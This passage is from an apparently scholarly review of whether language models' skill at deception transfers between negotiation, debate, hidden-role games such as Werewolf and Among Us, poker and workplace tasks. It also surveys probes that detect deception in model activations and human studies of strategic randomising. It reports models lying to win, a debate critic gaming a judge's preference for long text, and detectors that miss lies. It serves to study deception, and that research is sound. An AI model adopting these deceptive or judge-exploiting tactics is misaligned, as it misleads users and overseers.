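A model's tendency to deceive can change greatly from one negotiation to another. The lie rate of o4-mini-high was 6.4% in negotiations over several terms and 46.8% in negotiations over price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiating only over price leaves more room for claims that nobody can check, such as those about costs or rival offers. Such claims are cheap talk, so the models lied most where lying should, in theory, achieve the least, which is another reason not to treat a high lie rate as a sign of skill.

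### Shared structure or shared deception

Both price models in the six-task experiment scored lower at Job Interview than the untrained model, the Craigslist model by 3 points and the Marketplace model by 11. A general skill at deception should have helped them, because a player in Job Interview can win a better deal on one term by feigning interest in another. Both models probably carried over a habit of holding firm on everything, which works when price is the only term but prevents useful trades when there are several. The scores show no gain in deceptive skill, though this habit could have hidden a small one.

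Shared structure explains the pattern better. Training on one price task improved performance on the other, and Job Interview training helped with dividing items, where a player also has to give up some things to get others. But shared structure doesn't guarantee a gain, as the used-car results show. The Marketplace gain may have been so large because the untrained buyer was bad at the task and often told the seller how much it could pay. Learning not to reveal this is enough to improve at almost any haggling over a price.

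The models might also share a skill at predicting the other side, which could help both honest and dishonest negotiators. Hua and colleagues tested this by training models to imitate GPT-5.2's negotiations in four of the tasks, along with its written guesses about what the opponent wanted and would do next. These models scored 0.546 on average, compared with 0.500 for models that imitated only the moves. Models that were better at predicting the opponent's next action tended to score higher, but accuracy about the opponent's preferences made little difference. A single model trained on all four tasks also scored higher with the guesses than without them (0.525 against 0.495), but it was not tested on a new task.

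A direct test would train two Craigslist buyers the same way, except that one loses points for every false statement. An auditor that can see the buyer's private information, like the one in *Evolving Deception*, could identify the false statements. If both buyers improved equally at Marketplace, lying would not be necessary for the transfer. If the buyer that was free to lie improved more, the experimenter could remove its false statements from the Marketplace negotiations and see whether the advantage disappeared.

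## Transfer to debate

No known experiment trains or selects a model for deception in a game and then tests it in debate, or does the reverse. When He and colleagues trained models to deceive in hidden-role games, their tournament included no form of debate. Yuan and colleagues put game-trained models into a debate system, but scored only whether the final answer was right. The nearest evidence comes from studies that made debaters more persuasive without using a game first. Some of these studies test whether more persuasive debaters also get better at winning with a false answer.

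### The debate set-up

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two language models a science-fiction story and a question about it. One model had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a person or another model, saw the question, both answers and the arguments, but not the story. In each of three rounds, the debaters simultaneously wrote arguments of at most 150 words each. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

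Because the experimenters know the right answer, they can count how often the judge finds it. Human judges found it 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. Under consultancy, human judges chose the correct answer 78% of the time and model judges 54%.

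### Winning with a true answer and with a false one

A debater wins when the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each debater argue both sides and averaged the results. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same average. The average is a fair measure of persuasiveness, but it combines wins with correct answers and wins with false ones. The win rate with false answers alone is a better measure of deceptive skill.

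In a hypothetical experiment, two copies of a model each debate the same 100 questions, once on each side, against the same opponent and before the same judge. One copy then trains as a villager in Werewolf and the other as a werewolf, and both debate the questions again.

| Invented example | Wins with the true answer | Wins with the false answer | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy before training | 70% | 30% | 50% |
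| Trained as a villager | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Trained as a werewolf | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The model trained as a werewolf now wins 50 of its 100 debates for the false answer, while the model trained as a villager still wins 30. With the villager as the control, transfer on the false side is 20 points, more than the roughly 13 points that chance could explain. A researcher who looked only at the average would miss this transfer, because both models win 60% overall.

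A model's win rate when defending false answers can track changes in its deceptive skill only if the opponent stays the same. When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy defends the true answer and the other the false one, so the win rate with false answers is 100% minus the judge's accuracy. If the model improves equally at defending both kinds of answer, the judge's accuracy doesn't change and the improvement in deceptive skill goes undetected.

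Even against a fixed opponent, a debater can win with the false answer without being skilled at deception. It may have misread the story and mistaken the false answer for the correct one. The opponent may also have argued badly. When human judges chose wrongly in Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common reason was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the quotations were poorly chosen. Models also often conceded when they were assigned the false answer, so training could raise their win rate just by making them concede less often.

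### What selecting for persuasiveness does

Khan and colleagues made some debaters stronger by having one model write up to 32 versions of each argument and another pick the version most likely to persuade a judge. They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters and calculated two Elo ratings for each, one for defending correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Debaters did better when defending correct answers, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters.

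Stronger debaters can be better at deceiving even when the advantage of arguing for the truth grows with skill. Suppose a weak debater is rated 100 when defending true answers and 0 when defending false ones, and a strong debater is rated 400 and 200. When each debates a copy of itself, the judge should be right 64% of the time with the weak debater and 76% with the strong one, even though the strong debater is 200 points better at defending a false answer.

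Consultants argue without an opponent. As the same kind of selection made them more persuasive, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so they had more to gain from exploring deceptive approaches.

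Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model instead of selecting among its arguments. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on debate transcripts, then had it debate itself and trained it to prefer the speeches a judge model found more convincing. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. When the trained model debated its own copy, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than before the self-play training. The true side therefore gained more than the false side, although the false side may have improved too.

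Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant, and there the gain on the false side can be worked out. Let t be the share of true answers that the judge accepts and f the share of false answers. The consultant argues for each equally often, so

consultant's win rate = (t + f) / 2

judge's accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2

Training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50%, while the judge's accuracy showed no clear change. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the consultant's win rates with true answers (t) and false answers (f) must each have risen by about 14 points. Training therefore seems to have made the consultant more persuasive in general, whether its answer was true or false.

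The debater's new skill also carried over to another judge better than the consultant's did. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which they had not used in training, judge several versions of each model. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with the training judge's for the debaters, but only 0.51 for the consultants. Debaters had learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

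### Later results on truth and falsehood

Khan and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4-Turbo, and Arnesen and colleagues consider the link between skill and accuracy ambiguous even for models at that level. Later studies mostly report the judge's accuracy instead of separate ratings for the two sides.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on maths problems. One player writes a solution and a critic tries to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong. A critic that gets the judge to reject a correct solution has won with a falsehood, even though nobody assigns a true or a false side. In early experiments, the critic learned to write at great length and won on almost every problem. Most of the solutions were probably correct, since the model began training at an accuracy slightly below 66%, so many of these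 wins must have been for the false side.

The critic won by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts, a tactic that would help little against a judge without that preference. When Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic, and the solutions' peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. They think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains the players. They report that the critic in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also learned to win with spurious objections.

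Human judges' prior beliefs affect how to interpret a debate's result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Before reading the debate, 58.7% of the people chose the false answer. Afterwards, 42.4% did, so on balance the debates moved people towards the truth. Some model judges moved the other way. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the false answer 14.7% of the time before the debates and 21.1% afterwards, although the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2 became more accurate.

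People are easier to mislead when they hear only one side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive with true and false claims when the person had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were less persuasive only when the person was already confident of the truth. A judge who has not read the story usually lacks that confidence, which may be why a lone consultant can mislead them so easily.

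A debater's own opinion may also matter. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, though their arguments against their own beliefs tended to get higher quality ratings. The paper presents its results as support for the view that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But on a subjective question, a model can argue against its own opinion without saying anything false.

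*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) compared models in Mafia and debate. Models with greater general capability were better at playing the concealed Mafia member, but more capable debaters did not fool the judge more often. This is weak evidence that the two skills differ, because if a more capable model argues both sides, it may be better at both lying and rebutting lies. The judge's error rate may then stay the same even though the model deceives better.

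### Out-persuading debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, though not directly on deception, with almost 19,000 conversations in total. In the first, people rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy statements, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

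The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching, which included practice against the model that had beaten them, did not significantly improve the debaters. But when the experimenters limited the model to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters before coaching.

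These results don't show that the models were good at deceiving. The statements were political opinions, so a person who changed their mind did not necessarily come to believe anything false. The models were instructed to persuade by providing information and were not assigned falsehoods to defend. This was also not a debate in the usual sense, because no opponent replied and no judge compared two cases.

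The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell who was giving them false information. Their impression that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A deliberate liar might therefore escape notice just as easily, but the experiment doesn't show whether any of the inaccurate claims were deliberate.

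### Would training as a werewolf help?

A werewolf practises accusing others and defending itself in front of an audience that then votes. Training also made He and colleagues' model more likely to make accusations that nothing in the record can refute. That tendency would help in a debate where the judge can check quotations but not interpretations.

A debater faces an opponent who has read the same story and can check every claim, whereas most villagers can't know that an accusation is false. This objection is weaker than it seems, because replies appear to matter little in practice. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% when its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, were averaged, and 75% when it read both cases together. Letting the two sides see and answer each other added only 2 points. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026),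 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise found that rebuttals made verdicts on coding and logic problems neither better nor worse.

The judge in a debate also knows that one side is wrong, while a werewolf can hope to pass as innocent, but the difference in suspicion is small. With two werewolves among six players, a villager who knows nothing else should give each of the other five a 40% chance of being a werewolf, compared with 50% for each debater when either is equally likely to be wrong.

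The opponent's evidence is probably a bigger obstacle. Khan and colleagues found that judges did best when debaters could only quote the story and worst when they could only argue, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotations. Playing Werewolf lets a model practise inventing a plausible account, but not finding misleading passages in a long text. Training as a werewolf should therefore help more in debates without quotations, and more still in consultancy, where no one argues for the other answer.

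The judge would also be a new listener for the model, and He and colleagues suggest that a model may need to train against more varied opponents to learn deception that transfers. In the other direction, from debate to Werewolf, Arnesen and colleagues' debater most clearly learned to quote more evidence, but a werewolf has little to quote except what the other players have said.

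## Is there one deceptive ability? Comparing models across games and looking inside them

If deceptive skill is one general ability, models that deceive well in one game should also deceive well in others, even compared with models of similar overall capability. Tournaments have produced only weak evidence for this, partly because most of their scores measure winning rather than deceiving. Researchers can sometimes detect deception in a new setting from a model's internal activity, but that activity may look the same for a clumsy lie as for a skilful one.

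### Allowing for general capability

Suppose researchers score many models at Werewolf and at poker, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7. This looks like evidence of a common skill. But suppose each set also has a correlation of 0.8 with a test of general capability. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between the two games. The partial correlation measures what is left:

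partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two games, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability. With the invented numbers,

(0.7 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.17 from zero would take about 140 models, but the tournaments described here have between four and 18. Many of those are different sizes of the same model, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

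Even if the partial correlation of 0.17 is reliable, it could come from an imperfect capability test. If 10% of the variation in the test's scores is noise, the true correlation between each game and capability is about 0.84 instead of 0.8, and the partial correlation falls to about −0.04.

Correcting for general capability could also remove part of the skill the researchers are looking for, because tracking what other people believe helps a model deceive and may also help it on general tests. A better control might be each model's score on games that need similar planning and conversation but no deception.

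### Hidden-role games and bluffing games

*SocialGym* (He and colleagues) sorts its 22 games into five families: six matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, four economic games, four bluffing games, six hidden-role games and two games of open alliance-building. The bluffing games are Liar's Dice, Coup, Skull and Sheriff of Nottingham. Coup players claim to hold cards that allow certain actions, and Skull players place cards face down and bet on them without talking. In Sheriff, merchants try to get goods past an inspector, who may search their bags or accept a bribe.

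| Model | Rank, hidden-role games | Rank, bluffing games | Rank, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | Bags with contraband in Sheriff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 70% |
| Gemma3-27B | 3 | 10 | 5 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 4 | 6 | 83% |
| Gemma3-12B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 8 | 3 | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 98% |
| Gemma3-4B | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6% |
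| Qwen2.5-3B | 9 | 9 | 8 | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2% |

Models' ranks in hidden-role games and bluffing games correlate at 0.37, or 0.31 after controlling for MMLU-Pro scores. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.8, so the two kinds of games could share no skill or a great deal. Luck in individual games doesn't explain why the two rankings differ, because each ranking was consistent when He and colleagues compared random halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.94 for hidden-role games and 0.90 for bluffing games.

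But the bluffing ratings are a poor measure of deception. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came first at Sheriff while putting contraband in only 2% of its bags, and Gemma3-4B came second with 6%. As inspectors, they searched 84% and 64% of the bags whose owners offered a bribe, and those bags usually held contraband. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o mostly accepted the bribe. The two small models seem to have done well by playing honestly and searching suspicious bags, which helps explain why they rank so much higher in bluffing games than in hidden-role games.

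The hidden-role ratings combine skill at hiding a role with skill at finding the players who hide one. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B were about equally good as spies, with ratings of 1076 and 1050, but their ratings on the side that has to find the spies were 1296 and 603. In Undercover, ratings range from 815 to 1521 for the majority side but only from 781 to 995 for the hidden side. A model's position in the hidden-role family therefore depends heavily on how well it finds deceivers.

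Even a werewolf's win rate doesn't measure how often it lies successfully. When He and colleagues replayed Werewolf from the same starting positions without discussion, the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. Discussion had helped the villagers more, largely because it let the Seer report what it had learned. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without. Adding a private turn to reason to the games without discussion made little difference, so the villagers had benefited from what others said rather than from extra time to think.

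The models nevertheless differ most in conversation. Their Werewolf ratings spanned 725 points with discussion and only 232 without it. A better test of a common deceptive skill would compare ratings for the hidden side alone and check what the other players came to believe.

### Bluffing and winning

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) scored bluffing separately from winning. Seven models played 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones and can bet all their chips at any time. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 on each of nine aspects of play. The bluffing score depends on whether aggressive bets with weak cards were intentional, suited to the situation and successful. Another language model judged intent from the player's written reasoning.

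Profit at poker is a poor measure of skill at bluffing. Grok 4 had the highest scores for bluffing (0.83) and for reading opponents, but finished second in chips, with a profit of $3,705. Claude Opus 4.6 finished first, with $15,730, but came fifth on the average of the nine scores. Grok's profit averaged $74 per 20-hand session, with a margin of error of about $126, so its second place may be partly luck. The rankings by average score and by chips had a correlation of 0.57, which could easily arise by chance with seven models (p = 0.18).

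How often a model bluffs is no better a guide. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) had seven language models and three simple programs play a card game in which players collect sets of animals. A player can challenge an opponent for an animal by offering money cards face down. The opponent either accepts the money unseen and gives up the animal, or makes a hidden counter-offer, in which case the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth nothing, so a player can bluff by offering only those.

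Gemini 3 Flash, the highest-ranked player, bluffed in 8.8% of its offers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the lowest-ranked, in 25.7%. But the program that came second bluffed in 27.0%. It tracked the other players' cards and money and adjusted its offers to what each opponent could afford. An earlier workshop version, *CATTLE TRADE*, reported that pure bluffing strategies did badly, but this may have been due more to the players who relied on them than to bluffing itself.

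Careful spending was more closely associated with rank. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.77 points per coin spent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.23. The weaker model challenged an opponent for a goose when it had no money left, and lost to a counter-offer of 10 coins.

Some of the bluffs in this game worked whether or not they deceived the opponent. Gemini 3 Flash made worthless offers to opponents who had run out of money. An opponent without money cannot beat such an offer, and the challenger wins after three ties.

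Ranking the same models at poker and at Werewolf would allow a more direct comparison, but an overall Werewolf rating would mix deceiving with detecting deception. *Game Arena* (2026), a platform on which language models compete, uses a version with two werewolves and six other players. A model assigned a random seat in each game would spend about three quarters of its games looking for werewolves. A better comparison would set its rating as a werewolf against a measure of its bluffing at poker, not its poker profits.

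Rankings can also reverse within one game, depending on its length. In the four-player game So Long Sucker, a player must eventually betray an ally to win. In a January 2026 experiment, described only in a forum post, four models played short games of about 17 turns and long games of about 54. GPT-OSS 120B's win rate fell from 67% in the short games to 10% in the long ones, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 9% to 90%.

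The post presents this as evidence that short tests underestimate the ability to deceive. It could equally show that Gemini kept better track of a long game, since a win rate doesn't separate deception from tracking. A reader who tried the game reported that Kimi K2, another of the four models, kept making mistakes about who held what. Either way, the correlation between So Long Sucker and any other game would depend on the game length the researchers chose.

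### Deceiving and detecting

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated deceiving and detecting separately in a text version of the game *Among Us*. Two impostors hide among five crewmates. The crewmates carry out tasks, while the impostors fake tasks and kill crewmates when they can. After someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing the tasks or removing both impostors, and the impostors win by matching the crewmates in number or lasting 50 time steps.

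In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's first version of the study, every model starts with a Deception Elo of 1500. After each game as an impostor, its rating changes according to the result and the average rating of the crewmates:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If an impostor rated 1500 faces crewmates with an average rating of 1600, the standard Elo formula gives it a 36% chance of winning. It gains about 20 points if it wins and loses about 12 if it doesn't. A separate Detection Elo uses the model's games as a crewmate.

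The published version compares 18 models and finds that, relative to the others, those trained with reinforcement learning are much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In the first version, with 11 models and 810 games, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were well ahead as impostors but not as crewmates. If this pattern holds, telling lies and detecting them are at least partly different skills, so getting better at one may not improve the other.

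A model can also raise its Deception Elo by killing without witnesses or running out the clock, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without detecting anyone. The gap between the two ratings may therefore reflect planning on the map as well as conversation. Conversation seems to have mattered more in Hoodwinked, an earlier hidden-role game. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), O'Gara found in 2023 that stronger models deceived better mainly through more persuasive arguments rather than different actions.

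The pattern also reverses in some *SocialGym* games. GPT-5-mini was the best model at finding spies in Resistance but only average as a spy. In Undercover, the stronger the model, the better it played on the majority side compared with the hidden side. Whether stronger models are better at deceiving than at detecting therefore depends on what the game requires of each side.

### Deception in office tasks

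Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested deception in five simulated workplaces instead of parlour games. In three of them, one model asks another to approve something it should reject, such as computer code with a security flaw. In the other two, two models negotiate a meeting time or collaborate on research. They told the first model to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. The research task tested only persuasion.

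Across the three approval tasks, telling a model to deceive raised the approval rate by 31.2 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 5.7 for coercion. Some of each increase arose because models given these instructions could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. But the models told to persuade had the same extra chances and were not supposed to make false claims, so the 12-point difference between deception and persuasion is a reasonable estimate of what lying added. In the scheduling task, deception was again the most effective method, partly because persuasion and coercion more often ended in no deal.

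These models were instructed to deceive, so the results measure ability and obedience, not tendency. They also show that deception can work in several settings, but not that the same models are best at it in each. For persuasion, the models had no clear ranking because their performance varied considerably from task to task. The approval tasks are far more alike than Werewolf and poker are. If the ranking is unstable even across these similar tasks, it seems less likely that a single deceptive talent produces the same ranking in every domain, though deception might prove more consistent than persuasion.

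### Reading deception from inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used 5,120 activations from layer 20 of Phi-4, an open model with 40 layers:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀a₅₁₂₀

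probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The a's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers trained one probe on answers to factual questions paired with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then tested it on Among Us without training it on the game.

Given a random deceptive statement and a random honest one, the probe scores the deceptive one higher more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result held even when the probe was given only the statement and not the reasoning that the model wrote beforehand. Something in the model's activations therefore distinguishes deception from honesty in both trivia and a social game.

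That common element may just be a dishonest role, which both the training prompts and the impostor's instructions assign to the model. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o-mini judged whether players' outputs were deceptive, and crewmates almost never lied. A probe that detected only whether the speaker was an impostor would therefore have scored well.

The data for *Telling FIBS* (2026) can help separate probes for lies from probes for roles, because they include true and false statements by both impostors and crewmates. Crewmates rarely lie, so models had to be specially instructed to produce the 1,616 false crewmate statements. A probe for lies should flag those statements and not an impostor's true ones, while a probe for roles would do the opposite. But the data leave out statements that mislead without being false, which are a large part of deception as defined for this subject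 and perhaps most of the deception in Among Us. *Lies We Can See* cites a 2026 study by Milkowski and Weninger as finding that models playing the game mostly equivocate rather than lie outright.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, had less success in another game. They tested 38 models, and models from every family lied when it helped them win. They examined some of the models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. The features automatically labelled as deception rarely became active when a model lied strategically, and adjusting more than 100 of them did not prevent the lying.

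In a separate scenario about insider trading, deceptive and compliant answers did produce different patterns of activity. The contrast with the game may not reflect a difference between domains, because the method also changed. In the game, DeLeeuw and colleagues relied on the labels of individual features, which may have been wrong. In the trading scenario, they looked for patterns across many unlabelled features. Those patterns might also reflect differences in wording between the two kinds of answer, rather than anything specific to deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

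The two studies are compatible, because a feature can accompany lying without causing it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two features that detected deception well in Among Us, but adjusting them did not make the model lie less either.

### Why a shared signal is not a shared skill

A probe that separates honest from dishonest statements may not detect how skillful a lie is. Suppose two werewolves each claim to be the Seer. One accuses a quiet player whom the group already distrusts, and the other accuses someone whom the real Seer has just publicly cleared. Both know they are lying, so the probe may give both claims the same high score. But only the first is likely to survive the vote, because it chose a more believable target.

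The probe was trained on wrong answers to trivia questions, given on instruction, which require no listener and no skill at persuasion. If the same signal appears when an impostor lies, it probably represents something that simple and elaborate lies share, such as an intention to be dishonest or the knowledge that a statement is false. That signal would help catch a deceptive model, but it would not predict whether a model that plays a werewolf well could also mislead a debate judge.

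Poker is a harder case for such a probe, because a player who bets with a jack says nothing false. A probe trained on lies in Werewolf might miss the bluff, even in a model that is good at both games. The model could still be using a common skill even if the probe found no common signal. It could rely on the same ability to predict what others will believe whether it is lying, bluffing or explaining something honestly, and a probe built to separate deception from honesty wouldn't necessarily detect an ability used in both.

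To show that two domains share a skill, researchers would need to link the signal to successful deception. They could first check whether the signal differs between lies that worked and lies that failed on the same listener. They could then suppress it while the model plays Werewolf and while it negotiates. If the model deceived less well in both but played honest roles as well as before, the signal would be part of a common ability. Attempts to reduce lying by adjusting features have failed so far, though this may be because of the methods used rather than because no such ability exists.

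### A change in the kind of lie

Training could change how a model deceives without making it a better or more frequent deceiver. For example, a hypothetical assistant might tell outright lies in 50% of its conversations and partial lies, which mix truth with falsehood, in another 20%. After training on a hidden-role game, it might tell outright lies in 30% and partial lies in another 40%, so it would still deceive in 70% of its conversations.

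The assistant still deceives in 70% of its conversations, so its tendency to deceive has not changed. The game would appear to have made it more honest if we counted only outright lies, which fell, and less honest if we counted only partial lies.

These percentages don't measure skill either. To find out whether the assistant had become a better deceiver, the experimenters would have to check how often users believed each kind of lie.

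## What experiments on people show

Economists have studied professional footballers and poker players, who have years of practice at being unpredictable, to test whether that skill transfers to an unfamiliar game. The answer is disputed. Experiments on a market-entry game give clearer evidence that strategic skill can transfer between games, but whether earlier practice helped or hurt in those experiments depended on how the game was worded.

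### Footballers and a new card game

In penalty kicks, as in poker, a player who always does the same thing loses. The kicker and the goalkeeper each choose a side, and each does best to choose at random in the right proportions. This is the minimax strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result, which in games like these is also the equilibrium strategy. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that professionals in real matches succeeded equally often with each option, and that their choices did not depend on earlier ones.

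In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professionals and college students play two games in a laboratory. One had the same structure as a penalty kick, and the other, devised by the game theorist Barry O'Neill, was new to everyone. In O'Neill's game, each player secretly picks one of four cards. In a version with ordinary playing cards, one player wins if exactly one of the two cards is a diamond, or if both are from the same suit other than diamonds. Otherwise the opponent wins.

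Suppose the opponent plays the diamond with probability d and the other suits equally often. The first player then wins with a diamond with probability 1 − d, and with a heart with probability d + (1 − d)/3. The opponent is unexploitable when the two are equal:

1 − d = d + (1 − d)/3, so d = 0.4.

The same calculation for the other seat also gives 0.4, so both players should play the diamond 40% of the time and each other suit 20%. The professional footballers, from Spanish clubs, played the diamond 39.8% of the time and the other suits 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4%. The students were far from equilibrium in both games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the footballers' skill had transferred from the pitch to the laboratory.

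### Poker players who did not randomise

In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2009), Levitt, List and Reiley repeated O'Neill's game with few changes and replaced the penalty game with Hide and Seek, in which each player shows a red or a black card and should show red two thirds of the time. They recruited 46 students, 130 poker players at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas, and 32 people from three American soccer clubs, nearly all of them professional players. The poker players averaged 25 hours of poker a week, and 11 had won a major title. Levitt and colleagues also tested professional bridge players, whose game rarely requires randomising.

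No group played close to equilibrium. In Hide and Seek, the students showed red 61% of the time and the poker players only 56%. Depending on the role, 57% or 75% of the poker players were more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium mix. Over 75 rounds, only about 7% of players following that mix would be that far off by chance.

In O'Neill's game, the group averages came within a few points of equilibrium, but many individual players were much further off. Among the American footballers, 63% in one role and 25% in the other were off by more than 10 points. Only 5% of the Spanish professionals had been off by that much.

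A poker player might have good reason to abandon the equilibrium mix if the opponent plays badly. To test this explanation, Levitt and colleagues had 34 of the poker players face a computer. Against 21 of them, the program began with the equilibrium mix and then exploited any departure the player made from it. The researchers warned these players in the instructions that it would do this, but the players still did not play the equilibrium mix.

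The other 13 players faced a program that chose each card equally often, which is a mistake in both games. They won 57.5% of the rounds in O'Neill's game, where the best possible strategy would have won 62.5% on average. In Hide and Seek they won 50.9%, but always showing the right card would have won 75%, so they missed almost all of the available gain. Exploiting a predictable opponent is also part of poker.

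Levitt and colleagues think the players probably did not connect the laboratory games with their own. They asked twelve of the footballers whether O'Neill's game reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalties. When they asked the other 20 directly about penalties, five agreed that the two were comparable and nine said somewhat comparable. Many of these footballers may also have had little skill to transfer. Few professionals ever take a penalty in a match, and 44% of those asked about their strategy said they always did the same thing.

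The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. The Americans played 75 rounds in each role instead of 200 in a single role. They played against teammates in their own locker rooms, without screens to hide the backs of their cards. Levitt and colleagues say they don't know which of these differences, if any, explains the conflicting results.

### A second look at the footballers

Wooders (2010) re-examined the Spanish data in *Does Experience Teach?* and found that the professionals played less randomly than their totals suggest. Those who played a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second.

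If a player shows the diamond 46 times in the first 100 rounds and 34 times in the next 100, the total is exactly 40%, but an opponent who noticed the early excess could expect fewer diamonds later. A random player doesn't compensate in this way. Wooders also found that individual players' frequencies were not spread out as equilibrium play would predict. On all these tests, the students came closer to equilibrium play than the professionals.

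Other figures suggest that the professionals were too accurate to have been choosing at random. Levitt and colleagues report that in the penalty game none of them missed the equilibrium mix by more than 5 percentage points. Over 200 rounds, about one in seven players who randomized perfectly would miss by more than that by chance. The footballers may have been keeping their totals in balance, which is a skill the students lacked but is different from being unpredictable.

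Experience seems to help more when the new game resembles the old one. Van Essen and Wooders (*Blind stealing*, 2015) compared experienced online poker players with novices in a simplified form of Texas Hold'em. The experts' initial betting and calling frequencies were closer to equilibrium than the novices', although both groups varied too much from player to player. But professionals can be predictable even in their own sport. Kovash and Levitt (*Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, 2009) studied more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers seemed to throw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and successive choices were related in both sports.

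All of this evidence concerns randomising, which is only one part of bluffing. Players in these card games don't make claims, keep up a story or decide whether a lie is worth the risk. The comparisons also can't show that practice caused any difference, because people who are naturally good at mixing their choices may be more likely to succeed as professional footballers.

### Imitating a stronger firm

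Cooper and Kagel's experiments come closer to deception, and they controlled what people practised. In *The Role of Context and Team Play in Cross-Game Learning* (2007), one player runs an established firm whose costs are high or low with equal probability, and only that player knows which. The player chooses one of seven output levels, and a potential rival sees the output and decides whether to enter the market. Entering pays only if the firm's costs are high.

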